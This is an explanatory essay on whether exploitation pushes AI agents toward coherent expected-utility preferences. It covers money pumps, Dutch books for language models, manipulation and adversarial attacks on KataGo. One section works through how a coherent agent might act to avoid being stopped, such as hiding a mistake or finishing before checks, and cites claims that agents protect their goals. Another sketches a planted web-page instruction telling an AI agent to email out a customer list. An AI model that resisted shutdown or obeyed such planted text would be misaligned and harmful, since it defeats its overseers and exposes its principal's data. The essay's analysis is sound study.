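# Does Exploitation by Adversaries and Trading Partners Make AI Agents Coherent?

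## The argument that exploitation makes agents coherent

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how choices fit together with goals and beliefs. In each argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up giving something away for nothing. Philosophers and economists mostly use these arguments to debate what rationality requires of people. Writers on artificial intelligence also use them to predict that an AI agent with inconsistent preferences will lose money or time to whoever spots the inconsistency, that the losses will lead the agent or its developers to fix it, and that after enough fixes the agent will choose as if it were maximizing one consistent measure of value. If the prediction is right, people can know something about how advanced AI systems will behave before anyone has built them. One unwelcome implication is that such an agent may have a reason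 to resist correction.

### Preferences and expected utility

An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company, or a program that places orders. An agent prefers tea to coffee if it would take the tea when someone offers it both. This definition describes the agent's behaviour and assumes nothing about its internal workings. Economists write X ≻ Y when the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y when it prefers X or is indifferent.

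Most choices have uncertain results. A coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected monetary value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility theory keeps this arithmetic and replaces the pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes o of option X, p(o) is the probability of each outcome, and u(o) is its utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

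- Completeness: for any two options, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A diner with complete preferences can rank any two dishes on the menu or call them a tie.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. An office worker who prefers the café's coffee to the machine's will cross the road for it when the risk of an accident is tiny, and will stay in when the risk is large.
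- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then a chance of X (and otherwise Z) is better than the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z), whatever Z is. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water.

The theorem's utilities have no natural scale. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant changes none of the agent's choices, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. An agent is coherent if an observer can represent its choices as maximizing expected utility, however the agent arrives at them. The agent doesn't have to contain any utilities itself.

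### A loop that costs three dollars

Transitivity is easy to violate. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the less sugary cup when two cups taste the same. The drinker has a sweet tooth, though, and easily tastes the difference between one lump and three. If cups A, B and C have one, two and three lumps, the drinker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

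Suppose each of these preferences is worth a little more than a dollar. The drinker starts with cup A and $10. A waiter offers to swap A for C at a price of $1, and the drinker accepts because C is better than A. The waiter then swaps C for B and B for A, charging $1 each time. Every swap was an improvement by the drinker's own standards, but the drinker now has the original cup and only $7, and has no preference that would prevent the same trades from happening again.

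This is the standard illustration of a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with a sure loss even though the agent knows the trades in advance and its preferences allow each one. The agent must know the trades in advance because losing to someone with better information doesn't show that its preferences are inconsistent. But an agent with this knowledge can avoid the simple loop. A drinker who knows all three offers can reason backwards from the last one. Taking B would lead to buying A back, for $3 in all. Having C after paying $1 is better than that, so the drinker buys C, refuses B and keeps a cup that was worth the dollar.

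Gustafsson has a version that also works on drinkers with foresight. The waiter announces three offers. The drinker can pay $1 now to keep cup A, which ends the game. If the drinker refuses, the waiter offers to swap A for B for free. If the drinker refuses again, the waiter offers to swap A for C, also for free. A drinker who reached the last offer would take C. Refusing B therefore means ending up with C, and since the drinker prefers B to C, the drinker would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with B, and since the drinker values A over B by more than $1, the drinker pays to keep A, even though refusing all three offers would have kept it for free. This is a forcing money pump because the drinker's preferences require the losing step. In a non-forcing pump, the preferences only permit some of the steps.

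An agent can also waste resources without anyone profiting. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. Whatever an orange is worth in apples, she would have done better to make no trades. Alice followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

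Agents that violate independence can also be money-pumped. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Independence rules out this combination, because the second pair is the first pair played only if a coin lands tails. In Yudkowsky's demonstration, a switch determines which option from the first pair the person will get if the coin lands tails. The person pays a penny before the toss to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the person pays another penny to move it back to the certain $1 million. Leaving the switch alone would have saved money however the coin landed.

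### The prediction about AI

Steve Omohundro brought this reasoning into the study of advanced AI. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that AI systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour, and that almost all of them will then protect their utility functions from modification. In the accompanying talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained more explicitly that adversaries profit from finding an agent's irrationalities, so markets push agents toward rationality, and that natural selection does the same to species. Omohundro added that competitors can only put pressure on weaknesses they are currently exploiting, a limit that later retellings often drop. His argument for full coherence therefore relied on a self-improving AI that inspects its own workings and removes weaknesses nobody has exploited yet, provided this doesn't take too many resources.

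In Yudkowsky's version, developers do more of the correcting. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an agent with cyclic preferences over three Californian cities pays $50 for each taxi ride and is back in Berkeley after spending $150. Its programmers don't want this, so they fix the agent. Someone only has to notice the spending, and doesn't need to know any decision theory or diagnose the behaviour as irrational.

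People still make the argument. In a September 2026 invitation to mathematicians to work on AI safety, Levine writes that competition "may" select against exploitable inconsistencies, and gives this as one reason to expect agents that look like utility maximizers.

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales gives the most careful reconstruction of the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), which divides it into three premises. The first, exploitability, is that for each of the four axioms, someone can offer an agent that violates it a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss. The second, avoidance, is that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, will not be exploitable in this way. The third, informativeness, is that knowing that such systems behave as if maximizing expected utility helps people predict what they will do. The first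 two imply that these systems will satisfy the axioms, and the third makes that conclusion useful. Bales thinks all three are false as stated, but that weaker versions may be true.

### The missing pump for continuity and the disputed one for independence

Exploitability fails because nobody has a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and also prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A⁻ be A minus one penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. Then it prefers A⁻ to every gamble between A and C. If it holds such a gamble, it will pay a penny to remove the risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. This is not a sure loss, because the agent gets rid of a risk in return, though it looks extravagant. Gustafsson, who defends money pumps for the other three axioms, concedes that this one is only almost a money pump.

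Bales doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid this near-exploitation. A system that assigned infinite badness to the suffering of infinitely many people might pay a fixed price to remove any chance of it. But a swindler would struggle to turn this into an income, because the system could always check whether the swindler's offer was the best use of its money. This is probably the least damaging gap in the argument, since mathematicians have models of choice without continuity, and an agent that satisfied the other three axioms would still be fairly regular.

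The pump for independence is more open to dispute. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an online essay, points out that it works only if the agent reconsiders after the coin has landed. An agent that picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, which is called resolute choice, pays nothing to move the switch back. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments that such an agent must either act against its preferences at the moment of choice or change them, and if it changes them, it no longer has the preferences the essay set out to defend. This objection has some force as a claim about rationality but less as a prediction about machines, since developers could presumably train a program to stick to its plans whether or not doing so is rational.

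Researchers keep constructing new money pumps. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use only minimal assumptions about the agent to construct one for agents that treat bets with unknown odds differently from bets with known odds.

### Why a capable system might stay exploitable

The case for expecting AI to avoid exploitable behaviour is that such behaviour is incompetent, and developers, market selection and eventually AI systems themselves will put enormous pressure on AI to be competent. Bales accepts that this pressure will reduce exploitability but doubts that it will eliminate it. His first example is a company board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking is transitive, yet a board that decides by majority vote prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to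 X. Companies still use voting despite fierce competition, so either nobody is exploiting them in this way or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

Immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it looks. Being exploitable harms an agent only if someone exploits it, and an exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means. For example, an agent with a foolish attitude to some rare mineral is safe from everyone who has none of the mineral. A coherent agent is also still open to fraud, threats, and trading partners who know more than it does, which is how people usually take advantage of each other. An exploiter who can't use a money pump can try one of these instead.

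Making an agent immune to exploitation also takes effort and computation. The effort spent making its preferences coherent could have gone into teaching it finance, for example. Calculating expected utilities in full is computationally intractable once the agent distinguishes finely between possible states of the world, and some researchers argue that choosing as if one had done the calculation is intractable too. Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, because an agent can use a coarser picture of the world, approximate the calculation, or do it properly only in the situations it meets most often. All of these leave some incoherence. Yudkowsky agrees that a bounded reasoner can't avoid every incoherence. In an example on Arbital, an agent assigns a low probability to a theorem, then thinks of a useful lemma and assigns a higher probability to the theorem and the lemma together.

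Becoming coherent also has a subtler disadvantage for an AI that redesigns itself or trains a successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Say the successor prefers A to C. It will then pay to get A instead of C, and by the original AI's preferences, it is spending money to make things worse. So even an agent that understands money pumps has something to lose by making itself immune to them. On Bales's account, the avoidance argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that optimization will push AI systems toward approximate coherence, most strongly in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk.

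Informativeness is a separate problem, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. The coffee drinker who paid $3 to go in a circle might value three lumps at noon, two at five past and one at ten past, and have got exactly what they wanted. Saying that an AI maximizes expected utility is therefore informative only if we know what sort of thing its utility function is about. Gustafsson blocks redescriptions like this by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. That rule is reasonable for judging people, but it doesn't determine which outcomes a trained system will in fact distinguish.

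AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Katja Grace, partly repairs the argument. An agent that trades red balls for blue ones at rates anywhere between ten and fifteen to one is much more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to prefer its exact history of erratic trades. Real AI systems start out with something like preferences about money, points or clicks, so one would expect becoming coherent to make them better at pursuing those things. This seems right, but the prediction now depends mostly on what the system wanted in the first place.

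### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI often say that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In 2023, Thornley reviewed the theorems they cite and raised a more basic objection, that none of them states this result.

Losses play no part in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which connects four axioms to a utility function, or in the representation theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses from sets of bets, but they too constrain only beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities could still have cyclic preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it ties undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

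Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this hole, and they rest on assumptions about how agents choose. Completeness is the axiom they have most trouble supporting. An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that persists when either one is slightly improved. For example, a person may be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. If the person were indifferent, the extra dollar would settle the choice. The known pump for completeness is non-forcing, and Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so if completeness fails, much of the case for those axioms is also in doubt.

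One critic answered with a small theorem. If an agent assigns to every pair of situations a sum it would pay to move from one to the other, and no round trip makes it pay a positive total, then it cannot have cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it shows little, since an agent without cyclic preferences may still be far from maximizing expected utility, and an agent with a price for every pair already has complete preferences. The critic had already said that the setup assumed completeness, and thought that the writers Thornley criticized had been informal rather than wrong. Their disagreement was therefore partly about wording, and they agreed that the argument needs an agent that already has preferences of the right kind. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

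### From a possible loss to a changed agent

Even a perfect set of money pumps would only establish that incoherent agents can lose. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, makes the point that the expected utility theorem does not imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. Coherence pressure, meaning anything that makes an agent's choices more coherent over time, takes a sequence of events in the world:

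1. Somebody who can trade with the agent wants to exploit it.
2. That party finds the inconsistency.
3. The trades earn more than they cost to arrange.
4. The agent, its owner or its developers notice the loss and trace it to the agent's choices.
5. Somebody changes the agent.
6. The change affects choices beyond the ones that caused the loss.

A purchasing agent might rank three brands of office chair in a cycle, like the cups of coffee. To exploit it, a dealer has to stock all three brands, be allowed to make repeated exchanges, and work out the cycle from the agent's orders. The exchange fees must be worth the dealer's trouble. For the company to notice the loss, they must also be large enough to stand out in its accounts, but the dealer has reason to keep them small. If an accountant does notice, the obvious remedy is a rule against exchanging the same order twice. Such a rule is a narrow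 patch, a repair that stops one kind of loss but leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, including this cycle and any others it may have over couriers or software licences.

AI Impacts lists similar conditions for an agent that repairs itself. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation among preferences it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to bother with, and the agent has to be able to alter its own preferences. It also has to treat the loss as a reason to change. An agent that approved of every exchange might instead conclude that the whole series was a good deal. When developers do the repairing, they usually want the agent to share their preferences. This may also make the agent more coherent, but only to the extent that the developers are coherent themselves. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure toward coherence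 exists but may often be too weak to matter.

The argument depends most on the last step in the sequence. It concludes that a single utility function will govern every choice the agent makes, but each loss involves only a few of those choices. People seem to manage without such a sweeping fix. When they see a money pump coming, they decline the trade or drop one preference, and keep their other inconsistent preferences.

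An agent with incoherent preferences can lose resources even if nobody exploits it. Omohundro's traveller, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, wastes time and energy travelling in circles even if nobody profits from the trips. The argument therefore doesn't require an exploiter, but it still requires somebody to notice the waste and repair more than that one itinerary.

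A sceptic can also object that the money pumps in the literature are contrived. They need an adversary who knows the agent's preferences precisely and makes offers in a carefully chosen order, and it is unclear who would do this to a highly capable AI. Financial markets are the best candidate, but learning from markets never to trade currencies in a circle would not give an agent consistent preferences about anything else.

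The usual reply is that nobody expected perfect coherence, and that AI systems only need to be coherent enough that people cannot rely on their incoherence, for instance to shut them down. The full argument, given on Arbital, is that a sufficiently advanced agent can easily find and remove any inconsistency that humans can predict in advance, and that any inconsistency harmful enough to be worth noticing is worth removing, so humans could not see any inconsistencies that remained.

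This reply is good if the agent is much better than people at finding its own faults and is free to correct them. It hardly applies to an agent that cannot modify itself, or whose developers have other priorities. Arbital also admits that a predictable inconsistency might remain, either because it is harmless to the agent and so not worth even a little computing power to remove, or because the training process systematically overlooks one kind of incoherence. Arbital therefore warns against building a safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced AI turns out not to be coherent.

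### What coherence has to do with stopping an agent

An agent's coherence matters most clearly when its principal wants it to stop. A principal is a person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts and who may instruct, correct or stop it. Deference means accepting such a correction or order even when the agent's task favours carrying on. Suppose a coherent agent assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its task and 4 to being stopped early, and there is a 50% chance that the principal will stop it. Its expected utility is 7. If some action would cut the chance of being stopped to 10%, its expected utility would rise to 9.4, so the agent will take that action unless doing so also lowers its expected utility by more than 2.4. It might hide a mistake, for example, or finish before anyone checks. If the two utilities were reversed, the agent would have a reason to get itself stopped.

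Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess once someone switches it off, so almost anything that keeps it running is an improvement by its own standards. Its resistance to being switched off comes from its goal as much as from its coherence. A robot whose utility function ranked obedience above chess would be just as coherent, but it would let people switch it off.

But coherence does rule out one way of making an agent defer, which is to give it a preferential gap between stopping and carrying on. An agent with such a gap could still lack a preference when the task became slightly more rewarding, so it would have no reason to give anything up to influence which of the two happened. An agent with complete preferences must either prefer one option or be exactly indifferent, and any small improvement to either option ends the indifference. Thornley has developed this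 line of thought into a theorem about shutdown.

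## Three ways an agent can lose value to others

Losses create coherence pressure only if coherence would prevent them, and many losses don't come from inconsistent preferences. For example, an opponent in a game can learn an agent's habits and exploit them, or a fraudster can lie to the agent. If a company's AI agent loses money to a competitor, the company therefore has to work out how it happened before concluding anything about the agent's preferences.

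### Predictable play

In game theory, exploitability measures how much an opponent can gain from knowing how someone plays. The definition applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. A strategy in such a game can be mixed, meaning that the player picks moves at random with fixed probabilities. A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most against it on average. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but each player gets the same average payoff in all of them, called the value of the game for that player.

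The exploitability of a strategy s is then

exploitability(s) = b(s) − v

where b(s) is the average payoff of an opponent who plays a best response to s, and v is the value of the game for that opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time, and the value is 0. Now suppose that one player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The opponent's three moves earn, on average:

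- Rock: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- Paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- Scissors: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every time. It earns an average of 0.25 points a game, so the exploitability of the rock-heavy strategy is 0.25. Over a thousand games that comes to about 250 points. Paper still has a 25% chance of losing any single game, so the rock-heavy player is not certain to lose points.

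The exploiter needs to know the victim's strategy, or at least be able to practise against it. Watching a few hundred throws would be enough in rock-paper-scissors. In large games, nobody can compute a best response exactly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, put the number of decision points in one form of two-player poker at about 10^160. Instead of computing a best response, they trained a program to beat one opponent with a fixed strategy. The amount such a program wins is a lower bound on how exploitable the opponent is. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a similar method to train programs that beat a superhuman Go program but lose to amateurs.

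Exploitability measures an agent's worst-case performance, so it is a poor guide to general skill. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

The rock-heavy player's only mistake may be a false belief about the opponent, which is not an inconsistency. Suppose the player believes the opponent picks each move a third of the time. Given that belief, rock, paper, scissors and every mixture of them have an expected payoff of 0. Playing rock half the time therefore maximizes expected utility, so the player is coherent.

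This holds beyond rock-paper-scissors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the general result that a strategy is a best response to some belief about the opponents unless another strategy beats it whatever they do. Nothing in rock-paper-scissors beats rock whatever the opponent does, so even someone who always plays rock could be coherent, provided they were sure the opponent would play scissors. Assuming that each player is rational and believes the other is too doesn't help much, since the same entry notes that this doesn't guarantee equilibrium play.

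Coherence doesn't require a player to learn from losing. A player with an open mind will start playing scissors after seeing enough paper, but one who is certain that every throw is random can coherently attribute three hundred papers in a row to chance and carry on as before.

Becoming coherent can even make a player more exploitable. A coherent player who knows the opponent favors rock will play paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1 because scissors always beats paper. The equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 0, but it wins nothing on average from the rock-heavy player. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences can be unexploitable at this game by rolling a die to choose throws. So losses in games can push a player towards more balanced play, but there's no particular reason to expect them to make its preferences more consistent.

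### Sure losses without false beliefs

A money pump exploits only an agent's preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic version of the coffee drinker's loop, based on an example from 1955. A dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The new recruit holds the full professorship but prefers the assistant professorship because it pays more. For prestige, the recruit also prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. After three swaps at $20 each, the recruit has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

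The dean needs to know the recruit's preferences and have the contracts to trade, but he doesn't need to know anything about the jobs that the recruit doesn't. The recruit can be right about every salary and title. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, naturally calls this vulnerability to "manipulation", though nobody lies.

Consistent preferences would solve the recruit's problem, because at least one of the swaps would no longer be worth paying for. Foresight may also be necessary. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money, but an agent that accepts all of them must give everything back and pay a fee. An agent that only wants more money has ordinary preferences, yet it would still lose if it judged each offer separately instead of looking ahead and stopping at some point.

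There are also simpler remedies. Levy recounts that philosophers have suggested the recruit might "get the drift" after two swaps and refuse the third. That would be a narrow fix, like the rule against exchanging the same order of chairs twice, and the recruit's preferences would still be circular.

The equivalent for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probabilities of various stock returns. In one especially bad case, a model gave a probability of 40% that a return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 81.67% that it would fall in either, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If the model traded $1 bets priced at these probabilities, someone could buy a bet on each narrow range from it for about 78 cents in total,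 sell it a bet on the combined range for about 82 cents, and keep a little over 3 cents wherever the return landed.

The bettor in this example doesn't have to know anything about stocks. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) stipulates that the cunning bettor knows the agent's odds but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. An agent whose odds obey the laws of probability is safe from such bettors, at least when the number of bets is finite, but it may still be a terrible forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one that is certain every stock will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is coherent, and no set of bets at its odds guarantees a loss, but anyone with a normal view of the stock market could take its money.

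An incoherent agent, however, may lose nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that such an agent can always refuse to bet.

### Lies and planted instructions

Manipulation means using false claims, forged authority or planted instructions to get an agent to act against its own or its principal's interests. Coherence offers little protection against this, because a coherent agent acts on its beliefs whether or not they are true.

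Suppose a purchasing agent owes a furniture dealer £8,000 for office chairs. It receives an emailed request, apparently from the dealer, to pay into a new bank account. The agent thinks there is a 99% chance that the email is genuine. If it is, paying into the old account will delay the chairs and cost the company £200. If the email is a forgery, paying into the new account will lose the whole £8,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × £8,000 = £80 from using the new account and 0.99 × £200 = £198 from using the old one. A coherent agent that wants to save the company money will therefore use the new account, and if a fraudster sent the email, the company will lose £8,000 even though the agent was consistent.

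The fraudster needed to know which messages the agent trusts and what a genuine request looks like, but not which brands of chair it prefers. The agent held a false belief and may have misjudged how common fraud is. If it had put the probability of forgery above about 2.4%, the same calculation would have favoured the old account. Phoning the dealer would also have been worth up to £80, assuming that a call would settle the matter. Neither remedy changes what the agent wants. Coherence may make the damage worse, since an agent that keeps its beliefs consistent will pay the next invoice into the new account as well.

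An adversary can also plant an instruction, such as a line of text on a web page that tells any AI agent reading it to email out its customer list. An agent might obey because it falsely believes the line came from its principal. But it might also obey any instruction it reads, without any belief about who wrote it. An observer could represent that agent as maximizing a utility function that ranks following the latest instruction above everything else. The agent would be coherent, but anyone who could put text in front of it could take it over.

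Deferential agents also have this problem. An agent that stops when its principal tells it to will also stop for a convincing forged order. Making it ignore orders would remove the weakness and the deference together, so it is better for the agent to check where an order came from.

### A bad bargain is not a sure loss

Some agents do badly in trades without anyone exploiting them in any of these ways. Suppose an AI agent is selling a used desk for its owner, who would rather keep the desk than take less than £60. The buyer would pay up to £100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which a deal is still as good as no deal. Any price in between leaves both better off, with £40 of gain to share. The agent settles for £62, so its owner gets £2 of the gain and the buyer gets £38.

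The owner has reason to be disappointed, but is still £2 better off than without a deal. This isn't a money pump, because a money pump must leave its victim worse off than refusing every trade. It isn't manipulation either, unless the buyer got the price down with a lie, such as inventing a cheaper desk elsewhere.

Game-theoretic exploitability is harder to rule out, because the buyer may well have played a best response to a seller who gives in easily. But bargaining isn't a zero-sum game, and it has no single value to measure the buyer's gain against. Suppose both sides name a price at the same time and trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both name £62, neither can do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both naming £98 is also an equilibrium. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) mentions that in zero-sum games, one player's strategy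 from one equilibrium can be paired with the other player's strategy from another, and the result is still an equilibrium. This isn't true of bargaining, where a seller who insists on £98 and a buyer who offers £62 fail to trade. The agent also got no less than it could have guaranteed, since a buyer can always leave, and so no seller can guarantee more than keeping the desk.

A weak bargainer can also be coherent. If the agent thinks that asking for £80 has a 5% chance of success and will otherwise drive the buyer away, asking is worth 0.05 × £20 = £1, less than the £2 it would gain by accepting the current offer. To bargain better, it needs a more accurate idea of what buyers will pay. When an AI agent runs a shop or negotiates for someone, a low profit may therefore result from bad bargaining rather than incoherence.

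### A lie repeated in a cycle

The dean could also take $60 from a recruit with consistent preferences. Suppose this recruit ranks the full professorship first but would take any contract with a paid sabbatical over any without one. The dean falsely says that the assistant professorship now comes with a sabbatical, and charges $20 to swap contracts. He later says that the sabbatical has moved to the associate professorship, and then to the full professorship. The recruit pays $20 each time and ends up with the original contract and no sabbatical, $60 poorer.

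The trades are the same as in the money pump, but this is manipulation. If someone tells this recruit the truth, the payments stop. A recruit with cyclic preferences already knows the truth and may still pay if the exploiter arranges the offers well. The dean's scheme also fails the condition in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the exploiter mustn't rely on knowledge the agent lacks. A footnote there reports an alternative test from the philosopher Briggs, whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. The scheme fails this test too, since the recruit expected the first swap to end in a sabbatical.

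The repetition gives a coherent recruit a chance to suspect the dean. Suppose the recruit starts out 90% sure that the dean is honest, and thinks an honest dean would have a 1% chance of ending up with this story and a dishonest one a 50% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence, lowers the 90% to about 15%. But a recruit who starts out 99.9% sure will still be about 95% sure after hearing all three claims, and may well pay for a fourth swap. Both recruits are coherent, but the second trusts the dean too much.

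### One option under two descriptions

An agent might pay £50 for a train ticket described as having a 90% chance of arriving on time, but sell the same ticket for £40 when it is described as having a 10% chance of arriving late. A trader can sell the agent the ticket under the first description, buy it back under the second, and make £10 without saying anything false.

The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey had this sort of case in mind in 1926 when he wrote, in a passage that Armendt quotes, that it would be absurd for someone's choice to depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". Armendt argues that every Dutch book comes down to an agent valuing one thing in two ways, so that a bettor can sell it to the agent at the higher price and buy it back at the lower. He adds that the two things must be the same, or equivalent in every relevant respect, because it is not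 irrational to value different things differently.

If the agent knows that both descriptions fit the same ticket and still quotes two prices, it is vulnerable to a money pump, which quoting a consistent price would prevent. If the wording misleads the agent, for instance into believing that the first ticket is for a faster train, the trader is manipulating it.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how a language model could learn to price the same claim in two ways by imitating its training text perfectly. Suppose half the text is by an author who asserts the claim and writes formally 60% of the time, and half is by an author who denies it and writes formally 40% of the time. A perfect imitator will give the claim a probability of 60% when the question is formal and 40% when it is casual. A trader can then buy a $1 bet on the claim from the model for 40 cents by asking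 casually, sell it back for 60 cents by asking formally, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

Each answer is sensible on its own, because style is evidence about the author in the training text, but it stops being evidence once the trader chooses it. In tests on small language models, Dragonevskiy found that a trader could guarantee profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked by changing the question format or using negation. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant details to a prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times as incoherent.

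Some of these losses aren't strictly money pumps. The victim of a money pump must know the series of trades in advance. Andrews and Sarkar put most of their questions in separate sessions, to mimic questions from different users, so the model had no access to the other prices it had quoted. An agent in that position doesn't know what trades are coming, but its owner would still lose money if it traded at those prices. A shared record of quotes, with a rule against buying anything back for more than the agent charged or selling it for less than the agent paid, would help prevent this, though the model's beliefs would remain as inconsistent as before.

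| Type of loss | Cause | Remedy | Does the remedy require coherence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic exploitation | Play that an opponent can predict and beat | More balanced play | No |
| Money pump | Preferences that conflict with each other | Consistent preferences, or refusing the losing trades | Consistent preferences do; refusing trades doesn't |
| Manipulation | False beliefs or planted instructions | Checking claims and the source of orders | No |
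| Bad bargain (still better than no deal) | Impatience, or a poor guess at the other side's limit | Better information, or holding out for longer | No |

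## Self-play programs that beat champions and lose to weak adversaries

The board game Go has an unusually complete record of exploitation and repair. Researchers published a way to beat KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human. KataGo's developer trained the program against the attack, and researchers then beat the repaired program too. They reported the win rates and compute used in each round, so Go is a good place to check how far a repair extends beyond the attack that prompted it.

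### How self-play trains a Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network identifies promising moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. The search plays out some of those moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, and revises the first estimates.

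David Wu, who created KataGo, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026) that its network plays better with search than alone. The program therefore plays a huge number of games against itself, searching in every position, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the eventual winner. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats. Wu named the program after kata, the sequences of movements that karate students practise without an opponent.

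Self-play can remove weaknesses because a copy that finds a mistake in its opponent's play wins games by exploiting it. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But training only against the latest copy carries no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it but is just as easy to exploit. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become less common in games like Go as players improve, so a very strong program should rarely lose to a weak one.

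KataGo also learns about a kind of position only if such positions come up in its own games. If neither copy knows how to attack a certain shape, the network can keep misjudging it without losing games as a result.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies. A random player has trouble learning from a strong opponent because it almost always loses, so the researchers began with an older snapshot of KataGo that did no searching. They moved on to stronger versions as the adversary's win rate rose.

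A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules it was using. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. The researchers then added a narrow patch that stopped KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

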